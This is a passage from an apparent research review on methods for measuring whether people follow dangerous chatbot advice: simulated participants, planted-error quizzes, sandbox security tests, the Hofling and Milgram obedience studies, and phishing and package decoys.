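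Bean and colleagues tested simulated participants on a task much closer to taking advice from a chatbot by repeating their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. GPT-4o received the same scenarios, consulted the same three chatbots and answered the same questions, and was told it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients chose the right response in 57.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the real participants, and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, compared with fewer than 34.5%. Evidently, the model either failed to act as ignorant as instructed or described symptoms and used the chatbots' answers better than people do.

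The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios people would find hard, so a developer who used it to find the most dangerous topics would have learned very little. The simulated scores were only weakly related to the real ones for choosing a response, and unrelated for naming conditions.

Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients got the response right or all ten got it wrong. This is a serious flaw for studying dangerous advice, where the aim is often to find the few people who would follow it. If 2% of people would take a toxic dose and the model gives the typical answer every time, the researcher will measure a rate of zero, however many times they repeat the simulation.

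Maier and colleagues found a similar problem with donations. They asked the model behind their chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, to make the donation decision as if it were a participant. It gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Real people who decided without advice gave less than a third of that on average. A model trained to be helpful and harmless may likewise simulate people who are more sensible than real ones, and so understate how many would follow dangerous advice.

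Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o did, but their greater medical knowledge could make it harder for them to play someone who lacks it. Researchers would need to compare each new model with real participants on the same task, but they can't do this with seriously dangerous advice. Without that comparison, simulated participants are most useful for preparing a study. They can reveal a confusing scenario or suggest questions users might ask, and mistakes at that stage do little harm because the results still come from real participants.

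## Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that researchers use in place of a dangerous one. Participants might answer a question, diagnose an X-ray or divide up some money, and researchers see whether bad advice changes what they do. People who read a vignette, by contrast, only predict what they would do. The difficulty is finding a task that cannot hurt anyone but is similar enough to the dangerous one for the results to apply to it.

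### What the two tasks need to have in common

Participants in a stand-in task should be about as uncertain as the people they represent. Suppose researchers want to know how many people would take too much of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice. Hardly anyone would accept a chatbot's claim that Paris is in Spain, while nearly everyone might accept its figure for the population of a town they have never heard of. Neither rate would help much in predicting how people respond to advice about painkillers, which most people know a little about. Even someone who doesn't know the right dose may half-remember a warning and check the packet.

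Checking the advice should also take about as much effort in the harmless task as in the dangerous one. The maximum dose of a painkiller is usually printed on the box, so a person who thinks of checking can do it in seconds. If participants in a quiz can't look anything up, or can only check an answer by solving a hard problem, they will probably accept more bad advice than they would at home.

The harm a mistake can do is the hardest thing to reproduce, because researchers chose the task so that mistakes would do almost none. Irreversibility is also hard to reproduce, although its effect is less obvious. Nobody can take back a pill they have swallowed, which is a reason to hesitate. But a person who takes too many pills every day for a week has several chances to reconsider, while a quiz question offers only one.

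A harmless task used to compare two warnings can differ more from the dangerous task it stands in for, as long as the warnings work for the same reasons in both tasks.

### Quizzes with planted errors

Many researchers use a quiz in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

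When people opened the chat on a puzzle, they followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all those puzzles. The 79.8% figure is better for estimating how often people follow wrong advice once they have decided to consult a chatbot, and the 42% figure is better for people who merely have one available.

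Both figures include mistakes that people would have made anyway. Those who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of first, so many of those who "followed" it would have written the same thing without it. Accuracy among people with access to a faulty chatbot was 31.5%, so its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. That is still a large effect, but it is only about a third of the 79.8% figure.

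In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% against 74.6%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they asked for, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback.

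People motivated by money and feedback rejected more of the faulty chatbot's wrong answers, but they also did better without a chatbot. On a single puzzle that everyone did alone, accuracy was 64.2% with money and feedback and 42.4% without. With the faulty chatbot available, it was 45.5% and 30.7%. The chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. The difference between these drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation made the drop smaller.

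Shaw and Nave also can't say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, which told people within seconds that the chatbot had misled them. Someone who takes slightly too much of a supplement may get no such feedback for months.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, used monetary stakes and gave participants no feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In most of the experiments, participants who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier, so the researchers did not need to instruct an AI to mislead anyone.

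They recorded right answers and "I don't know" answers, but not how often people adopted the AI's answer. The remaining answers must have been wrong, so it's possible to work out how many more wrong answers people gave when they had access to the AI. These are the results of the fourth experiment, in which some of the 843 participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder of this with every question:

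| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points when no money was at stake and by 44 when it was. Money made people more careful whether or not they had the AI, so it hardly changed how many errors the AI added. People with access asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, instead of 5.3. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Without money at stake, wrong answers in that experiment rose from 38% to 92%.

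These effects are among the largest in the field, partly because the questions were obscure. Few people remember a fictional character's hairstyle, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI's answer against. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers, but 10 cents gave participants little reason to.

People follow wrong advice less often in some other tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public in an aircraft identification task. The public followed wrong advice from a computer in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 9% may be a share of all trials, including those with correct advice. If so, and if half of the trials had wrong advice, the rate among those would be 18%. Both rates are far below 79.8%, perhaps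 because participants could see the aircraft for themselves, though one of its features was hidden in the harder rounds.

The rate at which people follow wrong answers in a planted-error quiz therefore depends heavily on the questions, and also on how often the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot erred on about half of the puzzles and the film model on nearly every question, far more often than a current chatbot would in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

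Quizzes like these pose little risk to participants. A wrong belief about a film is harmless, and Shaw and Nave debriefed everyone at the end. But if a quiz included planted errors about medicines, researchers would need to correct them as carefully as they would after a vignette about a toxic dose.

### Doctors and wrong advice about X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave wrong advice to doctors, who, unlike participants in a quiz about puzzles or films, have training in the subject and good reason to care about it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor saw eight X-rays from a public database, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, and said whether they agreed with the diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human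 experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors were told that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. The other 44% must have accepted one, so radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice. The less specialised doctors accepted about 62% of it, with 42% accepting both diagnoses and 17% rejecting both.

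Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", which suggests a type of person whom training or screening could pick out. The results give little support for this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both, 25% would reject both and 50% would accept one, which is close to the real split. With two wrong diagnoses per doctor, the experiment could hardly distinguish gullible doctors from unlucky ones. None of the doctors' measured characteristics, such as experience or attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

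A bigger problem is that no group diagnosed the X-rays without advice. The researchers included cases that exploit known weaknesses in how doctors read chest X-rays, so some doctors would have missed the right diagnosis even without the wrong advice. As in Küper and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists, many of the errors that match the wrong advice may have had other causes.

The doctors in the X-ray experiment saw the suggested diagnosis along with the X-ray, without having to commit to an answer first. In this respect, the experiment was more like ordinary use of a chatbot than the dermatologists' was. Seeing the suggestion right away may have led the doctors to look for signs that confirmed it.

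The scoring was also crude. It counted doctors as correct if they rejected a wrong diagnosis, no matter what they proposed instead, and as wrong if they accepted the diagnosis with a slight change.

Radiologists who saw the advice labeled as coming from an AI rated it as worse than those who saw it labeled as coming from a colleague, but the two groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate.

The experiment was safe because the diagnoses affected no patients, and MIT's review board exempted it from full review. The lack of consequences for patients is also the experiment's main weakness as a stand-in. The doctors knew that nobody would be treated based on their answers, and their reward was entry into a raffle. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based study poorly captures the risk of a real decision and that doctors may have looked at the cases less carefully than they would at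 work.

### Tasks with real money

Researchers can't risk participants' health, so some experiments put money at stake instead and test whether people follow advice to cheat. In a common version, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Researchers never learn who lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people did. They can estimate how much lying the advice added by comparing groups with and without it.

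*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Leib and others in which people lied more for money after reading AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty. Participants followed AI and human advice to a similar extent. This is unusually direct evidence for a proxy task, since they told real lies for real money.

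But following advice to cheat earns a person money, while following advice to take a toxic dose does not. Many participants presumably wanted the money already and needed only an excuse. A later experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that advice can provide one. They let people give up some of their own money to punish others for selfish decisions. People punished a selfish decision less if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, from either an AI or a human, than if the decision-maker had received no advice.

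Cheating tasks are therefore a better stand-in for advice that people hope to hear. Someone who wants to drink while taking a medicine, or to claim a tax deduction they aren't entitled to, may be looking for permission, and a chatbot can give it. These experiments are much less informative about advice that nobody already wants to follow, such as eating bromide.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since donations did not differ significantly whether people received advice from a chatbot, from a human or from no one. Whether the experiment could have found a difference depends on what the advisers recommended.

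Of the 572 participants, 423 made donation decisions and the rest served as human advisers. The chatbot named a sum in 63.9% of its conversations and the human advisers in 33.3% of theirs. The suggested sums averaged £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans. People who got no advice gave £30.40 on average. If everyone would have given that much without advice, and everyone who heard a suggested sum gave exactly that sum, the chatbot would have raised the average donation by about £4.00 and the human advisers by about £1.80, a difference of only about £2.20.

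The experiment was far too small to detect that. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups from about £8 less after the chatbot's advice to £3 more. The true difference would have had to be nearly £8 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. We would therefore expect the experiment to detect no difference between chatbot and human advice whether people followed the advice closely or ignored it.

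The comparison with the group that got no advice is a little more informative. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less than that group, although following its suggestions should have led them to give more. This doesn't fit the idea that everyone gave the amount the chatbot suggested. But the chatbot tended to adapt to what each person already had in mind, so its suggestions may have been highest for people who were going to be generous anyway. In that case, we can't assume that following them would have increased giving.

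To measure whether people follow advice, researchers would have to vary it. They could randomly assign participants to a chatbot that argues for giving £10 or one that argues for giving £80, then compare the donations. With advice that far apart, even a small tendency to follow it would show up in the donations. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, a rule economists generally insist on, so they would have had to word the instructions carefully, for instance by saying that the chatbot might argue for a particular sum.

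### When one harmless task fails to predict another

Researchers can compare two harmless tasks, one closer to a real decision than the other, even though they can't compare a quiz with a real overdose. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using 24 pictures of food and a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of them. In the first experiment, 183 people saw how much fat was in each meal and predicted what the AI would say about it. Researchers often use prediction tasks like this to test whether people understand an AI. In the second experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation.

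The AI explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Among people predicting the AI's answers, 62% preferred the similar meals and 58% trusted that version more. Among those making their own decisions with explanations, 63% preferred the list of ingredients and 65% trusted that version more. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have chosen the version that most people liked less when making decisions.

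Showing similar meals would have been safer, however. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time if they saw similar meals and 48% of the time if they saw a list of ingredients, which was the explanation they trusted more. The prediction task had shown no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

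The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention. People predicting an AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while describing their thoughts aloud, and most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them think harder. Asking participants to explain themselves while they decide whether to follow dangerous advice could therefore make them more cautious than they would be at home.

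Buçinca and colleagues' result doesn't show that harmless tasks in general fail to predict dangerous ones. Their "actual task" was itself an online quiz, and participants didn't eat anything. They compared two types of explanation on a single topic, and only 65 people saw explanations while making their own decisions. The result is still a warning, because their two tasks, which used the same pictures and nearly the same AI, were much more alike than a puzzle quiz and a real decision about medicine.

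Later work found that a test can mislead even when the right people are doing their own job. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) revisited a study in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases with an AI's help. The earlier researchers concluded that explanations of the AI's score made the analysts more accurate. But they had used a set of purchases of which half were fraudulent, required analysts to accept or reject each one, and counted every mistake equally.

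Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same analysts and used the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. They let the analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and measured mistakes by the money they would cost. As a control, they showed random or irrelevant explanations for some purchases. This time they found no evidence that the explanations helped.

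Each of these changes has a counterpart in tests of dangerous advice. In ordinary use, a chatbot isn't wrong half the time, a user can ask a pharmacist instead of choosing between yes and no, and a mistake about a vitamin is less serious than a mistake about a blood thinner. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and a researcher designing a proxy task can't assume that any of them is unimportant.

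### From a wrong quiz answer to a wrong dose

There is a reasonable case that harmless tasks bear on whether someone would take the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot recommended it. To a person who doesn't notice the danger, a question about a dose is much like a quiz question. They read a fluent answer to something they don't know and have to decide whether it is worth checking. Like the bromide patient, they probably feel no fear that would make them more careful than someone doing puzzles.

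The quizzes also suggest that using AI can make people more confident when they should be more cautious, and someone who feels sure about a medicine dose is unlikely to check the leaflet. People with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those exposed to more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. On the film questions, confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it.

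One objection to using harmless tasks is that a quiz answer commits participants to very little. They have to enter something before they can move on, and copying the chatbot is usually the quickest way to finish. With a medicine, the easiest thing is to do nothing. Taking it means getting the pills, counting them out and swallowing them, and the person may see the maximum dose on the packet. The film quiz partly answers this objection, because participants could decline to answer and almost none did when the AI was available. But declining still meant typing "I don't know", which is about as much work as typing "green", while not taking pills requires no work.

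People also have far more reason to protect their bodies than their quiz scores. A ten-cent incentive reduced wrong answers among people with access to the AI from 87% to 76%, and the prospect of liver damage might reduce them much further. But Johnson's experiment with imaginary creatures gave a hint that higher stakes may not help at all, though the difference in reliance between its two groups was not statistically significant. Someone who is in pain or frightened about a symptom may also want an answer more than a participant wants the answer to a quiz question.

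I think a quiz is decent evidence of whether people accept an answer, but poor evidence of whether they act on it.

The share of people who take a wrong dose is roughly the share who accept the advice multiplied by the share of those who then act on it. If 80% accept the advice and 5% of them act, 4% take the dose. If half of them act, 40% do. A quiz can help estimate how many people accept the advice but not how many of them act on it, and it misses people who take the dose without really believing the advice.

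The second number is probably highest when the danger is hidden and the action is easy, as when someone takes two tablets instead of one from an open bottle. Quiz results are most relevant to advice of this kind and least relevant to advice that sounds alarming or takes weeks to carry out.

Researchers could get closer to the real situation with a task in which participants act on the advice. For example, participants could use a chatbot's instructions to fill a weekly pill organiser with sweets for an imaginary patient, with the medicine's leaflet on the table. For some participants, the chatbot would recommend twice the maximum dose. Nobody would swallow anything, but researchers could see who opened the leaflet and who put in too many sweets. They can similarly watch people change security settings on a practice computer. The pill task would still leave out fear, because the sweets are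 harmless.

The same participants could take a quiz with planted errors. If those who accepted the wrong answers were no more likely to overfill the organiser, the quiz would have failed to predict behaviour in another harmless task, and there would be little reason to trust it to predict whether people would take a real overdose.

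## Letting people act where the advice can do no damage

Researchers can let people carry out bad advice safely by replacing the dangerous object with a harmless one, such as by filling a pill organiser with sweets. They can also use a *sandbox*, a practice environment where participants' actions work normally but change nothing outside it. A third method is to let people act in a real setting and stop them just before they do any damage. All of these methods give a revealed measure, since researchers watch what people do.

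### A practice computer with bad security advice

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) used a sandbox to test advice about computer security. They told 15 people to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a laptop to set up. The laptop was really a virtual machine, a copy of Windows that runs in a window on another computer. Next to it was a chatbot that supposedly specialised in security. None of the participants worked in security, and all believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

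Each person had five tasks: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen to lock itself. The researchers varied the order. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, so each piece of bad advice reached between five and seven people. The bad advice included using a password of three or four characters and running several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot also gave reasons, claiming for instance that long passwords were out of date. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were, and the researchers checked the computer's logs to see what they had done.

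Eight people carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. Lit and colleagues also report that participants used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks. These figures are inconsistent, because eight people following two pieces of advice and four following one would make 20 tasks. Perhaps the lower figure excludes tasks that participants thought they hadn't finished. Either way, 80% of people followed at least one piece of bad advice, but people followed it in only 53% to 67% of the tasks.

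Only one participant trusted the advice to turn off the screen lock, and that person turned it off. The antivirus advice fooled more people, probably because it sounds sensible that a second program would catch what the first one missed. One participant called it "a smart move". In practice, two antivirus programs can interfere with each other.

Some people followed advice they distrusted. The researchers classified participants as trusting the bad advice in 11 tasks and distrusting it in 17, with two tasks unclassified. Since people followed it in at least 16 tasks, they must have distrusted it in at least three of those. One participant asked several times how to make a secure password and thought the chatbot gave no good reason for its advice, but still made a password by combining the name of someone they knew with their pet's name. Another had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions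 but followed them because they knew nothing about firewalls.

There may have been more such cases. When someone rated their trust three out of five, the researchers used other evidence, including what the person did, to decide whether to count it as trust. Some people who doubted the advice but followed it may therefore have been counted as trusting it.

Participants in the sandbox often judged the chatbot by whether its directions around Windows were right, which a vignette would probably have missed. One of them refused to turn off the screen lock, yet rated the chatbot higher than on the previous task, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find the setting. Correct directions may therefore make a chatbot's advice about which settings to change seem more reliable.

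A sandbox also protects people from mistakes that researchers didn't plan. The chatbot meant to give good advice sometimes gave poor advice, such as waiting 30 minutes before locking the screen, and Lit and colleagues found some of these errors only when they read the logs. Some of the errors could have created security holes on participants' own computers.

### Why the practice computer may exaggerate

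With 15 participants, the result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 96% for the share who followed at least some of the bad advice, and about 27% to 79% for the share who followed all of it. The groups for each task are too small to rank the five kinds of advice reliably.

A more serious problem is that the researchers told participants to ask the chatbot and, for most tasks, described the goal as a setup based on its advice. Someone who opened a firewall port may have been following the researchers as much as the chatbot. One participant said, "I trust it because I was told to use it". The researchers had also blocked the internet, so nobody could look anything up.

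Lit and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt they had to finish the tasks because someone was watching, but argue that an employee whose company provides a chatbot is in much the same position. This defence is fair if the employee is new, alone and under instructions to use the chatbot. But most employees can open a search engine or call the IT department, and people using ChatGPT at home haven't been told to follow its advice.

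The study also had no baseline, and many people put a pet's name in their password without any help from AI. The encryption task is even harder to interpret, because following the bad advice meant leaving the drive as it was. One participant got contradictory answers, became confused and left the drive unencrypted. The researchers described this as following bad advice. A control group with the same laptop and a search engine would show how many people leave the drive unencrypted without the AI's advice.

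Participants had little reason to protect a laptop that wasn't theirs. A power cut and software errors also destroyed the logs of three participants, including the one who doubted the firewall instructions, so the researchers had to rely partly on what those three said they did.

Researchers could fix most of these problems. They could ask participants to set up the laptop securely, give them both a chatbot and a browser, and record which they use. They could also pay participants a bonus if the laptop survives a simulated attack. But a study of computer security still wouldn't reveal much about whether people would follow a chatbot's advice about pills.

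### Stopping nurses before they reach the patient

Two hospital studies suggest that whether people follow an instruction depends a great deal on whether they can check it. In the first, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a man telephoned nurses on their wards, claimed to be a doctor they had never met, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the paperwork later.

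The nurses had several reasons to refuse, and none took specialist knowledge to see. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, hospital rules didn't allow telephone orders for medication, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum dose. Yet 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and the researchers stopped them before they reached the patient.

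Hofling's team had invented the drug, and the capsules held a harmless placebo, so the patient would have been safe even if nobody had stopped the nurse in time. Any study that relies on stopping people needs a backup like this, because a participant could swallow a pill before a researcher can reach them.

The team also described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would do. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug. So only 2 of 33 people (6%) expected to do what 21 of the 22 nurses in the experiment (95%) did. Simply Psychology points out that these 33 people were not a true control group, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

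In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried something similar with Valium, a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to their colleagues as usual. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of students' revision notes. Both the drug and the chance to consult colleagues had changed, so we can't tell how much of the drop each caused. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors by then.

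The 1977 result (11%) is much closer than Hofling's own result to what his questionnaire group predicted. Perhaps its members imagined an ordinary shift, with drugs they recognised and a colleague nearby. If so, they weren't especially bad at predicting their own behaviour, but had pictured a different situation from the one the other nurses faced in the experiment.

The participants at the practice computer were more like Hofling's nurses than those in the 1977 study, since many didn't know the subject and none could consult anyone else. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine late at night may be in a similar position, but someone who asks about paracetamol with a pharmacist nearby is not. A study could include both situations by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a way to check the advice.

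Neither hospital figure is a reliable estimate of how many people would obey a chatbot. Carrying out doctors' orders is part of a nurse's job, and a nurse who refuses one can face consequences at work. The danger was also to the patient rather than the nurse.

The point at which researchers step in also affects the result. A nurse walking towards a patient has given stronger evidence that she would comply than one who has only agreed on the phone, but she could still turn back at the bedside. Researchers who stop people early therefore count some as complying who would have changed their minds.

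Hofling's nurses had no chance to consent, and some were very distressed, according to Get Revising. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* uses a simulated clinical scenario instead of a working ward to test whether trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics become more obedient when they have a lot to keep in mind.

### Cutting Milgram's experiment short

If harm or distress builds up gradually, researchers can end a study before the worst part. The best-known example comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s.

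Volunteers thought they had joined a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who read word pairs to a "learner" in another room and pressed a switch to give him an electric shock whenever he made a mistake. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch with each mistake. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. He protested as the voltage rose and later fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on.

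In the first published version, 26 of 40 people (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. In another version, where participants could choose the level themselves, one of 40 did. This baseline shows that the orders caused nearly all of the extreme shocks.

Milgram is known for the 65% figure, but he ran many versions of his experiment and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end. The rate depended on factors such as how forceful and consistent the experimenter was and how far away he stood. Milgram's experiments therefore don't give a single obedience rate that can be applied to other settings.

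Many participants in Milgram's obedience experiments were visibly distressed, and psychologists still argue about whether the experiments were justified. Later ethics rules made it almost impossible to repeat them in full. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a shorter version that ended at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. Burger chose this point because 79% of the people who went past it in Milgram's comparable experiment had continued to 450 volts. He also screened out people whom the study might upset, gave participants a much weaker sample shock than Milgram had, and told them as soon as the session ended that the learner had received no shocks.

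In Burger's main condition, 70% of people were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. Alan Elms, who had been Milgram's research assistant, points out in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that the difference is nowhere near statistically significant. He had hoped people had become less obedient since Milgram's experiments.

The 150-volt point works as a surrogate endpoint, and the evidence for it is better than for most surrogates. It has some support on both of the associations that medical researchers look for, one across individuals and one across whole experiments. Participants who passed 150 volts usually went to the end. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, which analyzed eight of the experiments, found that those with less obedience overall had more people refusing at 150 volts. It found no such relationship for refusals at other voltages.

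Burger's experiment did not measure how many people would have gone to the end. If Milgram's figure of 79% had held for those who were ready to continue, the rate of full obedience would have been about 55%. This estimate assumes that the figure still applied more than 40 years later to a screened group who had felt a weaker shock, and nobody in Burger's study had to decide whether to keep going after the learner stopped answering.

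Elms thinks those later decisions are what made Milgram's results relevant to atrocities, and that Burger removed them. He also notes that in the same eight experiments, about 63% of the people who refused did so at some other voltage. A study that ends at 150 volts misses everyone who would have stopped later. Likewise, a study of chatbot advice that ends when someone orders a supplement would miss people who would stop taking it after a few days. It would also underestimate the effect of a warning that works mainly by making people reconsider once they feel ill.

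Screening can also distort the measured rate, in either direction. Burger excluded people who had heard of Milgram's work and people whom the study might have upset. Elms suspects that the first group, and some of the second, would have been among the most likely to refuse. If so, excluding them raised the measured rate. In a study of chatbot advice, screening out people in a crisis may lower it.

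Elms concludes that Burger's method can't give a level of obedience to compare with Milgram's, but that researchers can use it to study what makes people more or less obedient. Burger had already started to do this by adding a second "teacher" who refused to go on.

### Whether people believed the shocks were real

Milgram's participants may have obeyed because they guessed that nobody was getting hurt. If so, his obedience rates overstate how many people would cause real harm, and other safe tests could have the same problem.

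The evidence is mixed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) draws on an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's assistants and reports that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter recorded straight after the sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, they found that most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed.

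However, a Scientific American article by the team behind another reanalysis says the evidence is strongly against the idea that people obeyed because they doubted the shocks were real. People who went to 450 volts also have a motive to say afterwards that they never believed the shocks were real. Asking about belief before revealing the truth avoids part of this problem, but the question itself may make participants suspicious.

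A recent study of the Milgram recordings is relevant to what researchers should count as obedience. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 sessions for the five steps participants had to complete with every shock, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). People who went to the end always pressed the switch, but they skipped at least one step or did it wrongly in 48.4% of the shock sequences. Many read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules less often, in 30.6% of the sequences before they stopped.

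A researcher who scored people by the share of instructions they followed would have rated some of the most dangerous participants as less obedient than those who quit. As with a chatbot's answer, the important measure is whether they took the dangerous step.

### When a robot gives the orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, with ten buttons ending at 150 volts, to find out whether people would obey a robot. A professor gave the orders to 20 participants, and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. Science in Poland reports in *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped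 at the eighth.

The 90% isn't directly comparable with Burger's 70%. Grzyb and colleagues counted people who pressed the 150-volt button, while Burger counted those who were ready to continue after pressing it and hearing the learner's demand.

The result also leaves open whether people obey robots and professors equally. With 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. When nearly everyone obeys, there is also little room for a difference to appear. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard role also went to 150 volts. A task that half the participants refuse would be better for comparing advisers.

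People may also have obeyed the university behind the robot. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, participants could give each other real but mild shocks, without a cover story. When the researchers asked those who had obeyed every order why, reasons related to helping science came up 31 times out of 70. Others said the pain was tolerable. Neither motive applies when someone uses a chatbot at home, so a laboratory test may exaggerate the chatbot's influence.

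### Decoys in everyday use

Companies commonly use simulated phishing campaigns to test dangerous behaviour safely among their own staff. The employer sends out imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords, with a link that leads to a harmless page. The employer records who clicks the link and who goes on to type in a password, so it can calculate the share of recipients who do each.

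In a simulated phishing test, clicking a link is a weaker measure than typing a password. Security software often opens links automatically to check them, and a person may click out of curiosity. Typing a password is much closer to the harmful act, and it does no damage if the page discards what people enter. The rate also depends on how convincing the email is, so a company testing whether training helped needs to use equally convincing emails before and after.

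An employer could test whether staff follow dangerous advice from its office chatbot by having the chatbot send a random group of them to a fake login page and counting how many enter their passwords. The rate would be more informative if another group received the same link by email, because some people type their password into any login page.

Software packages offer a different kind of decoy. Programmers often install ready-made code by typing its name into a command, and chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and put malicious code behind it, which security researchers call *slopsquatting*. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that newer models still invent 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mention. Even the best model tested produced 605 different false names over 39,969 prompts. People had already registered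 some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware.

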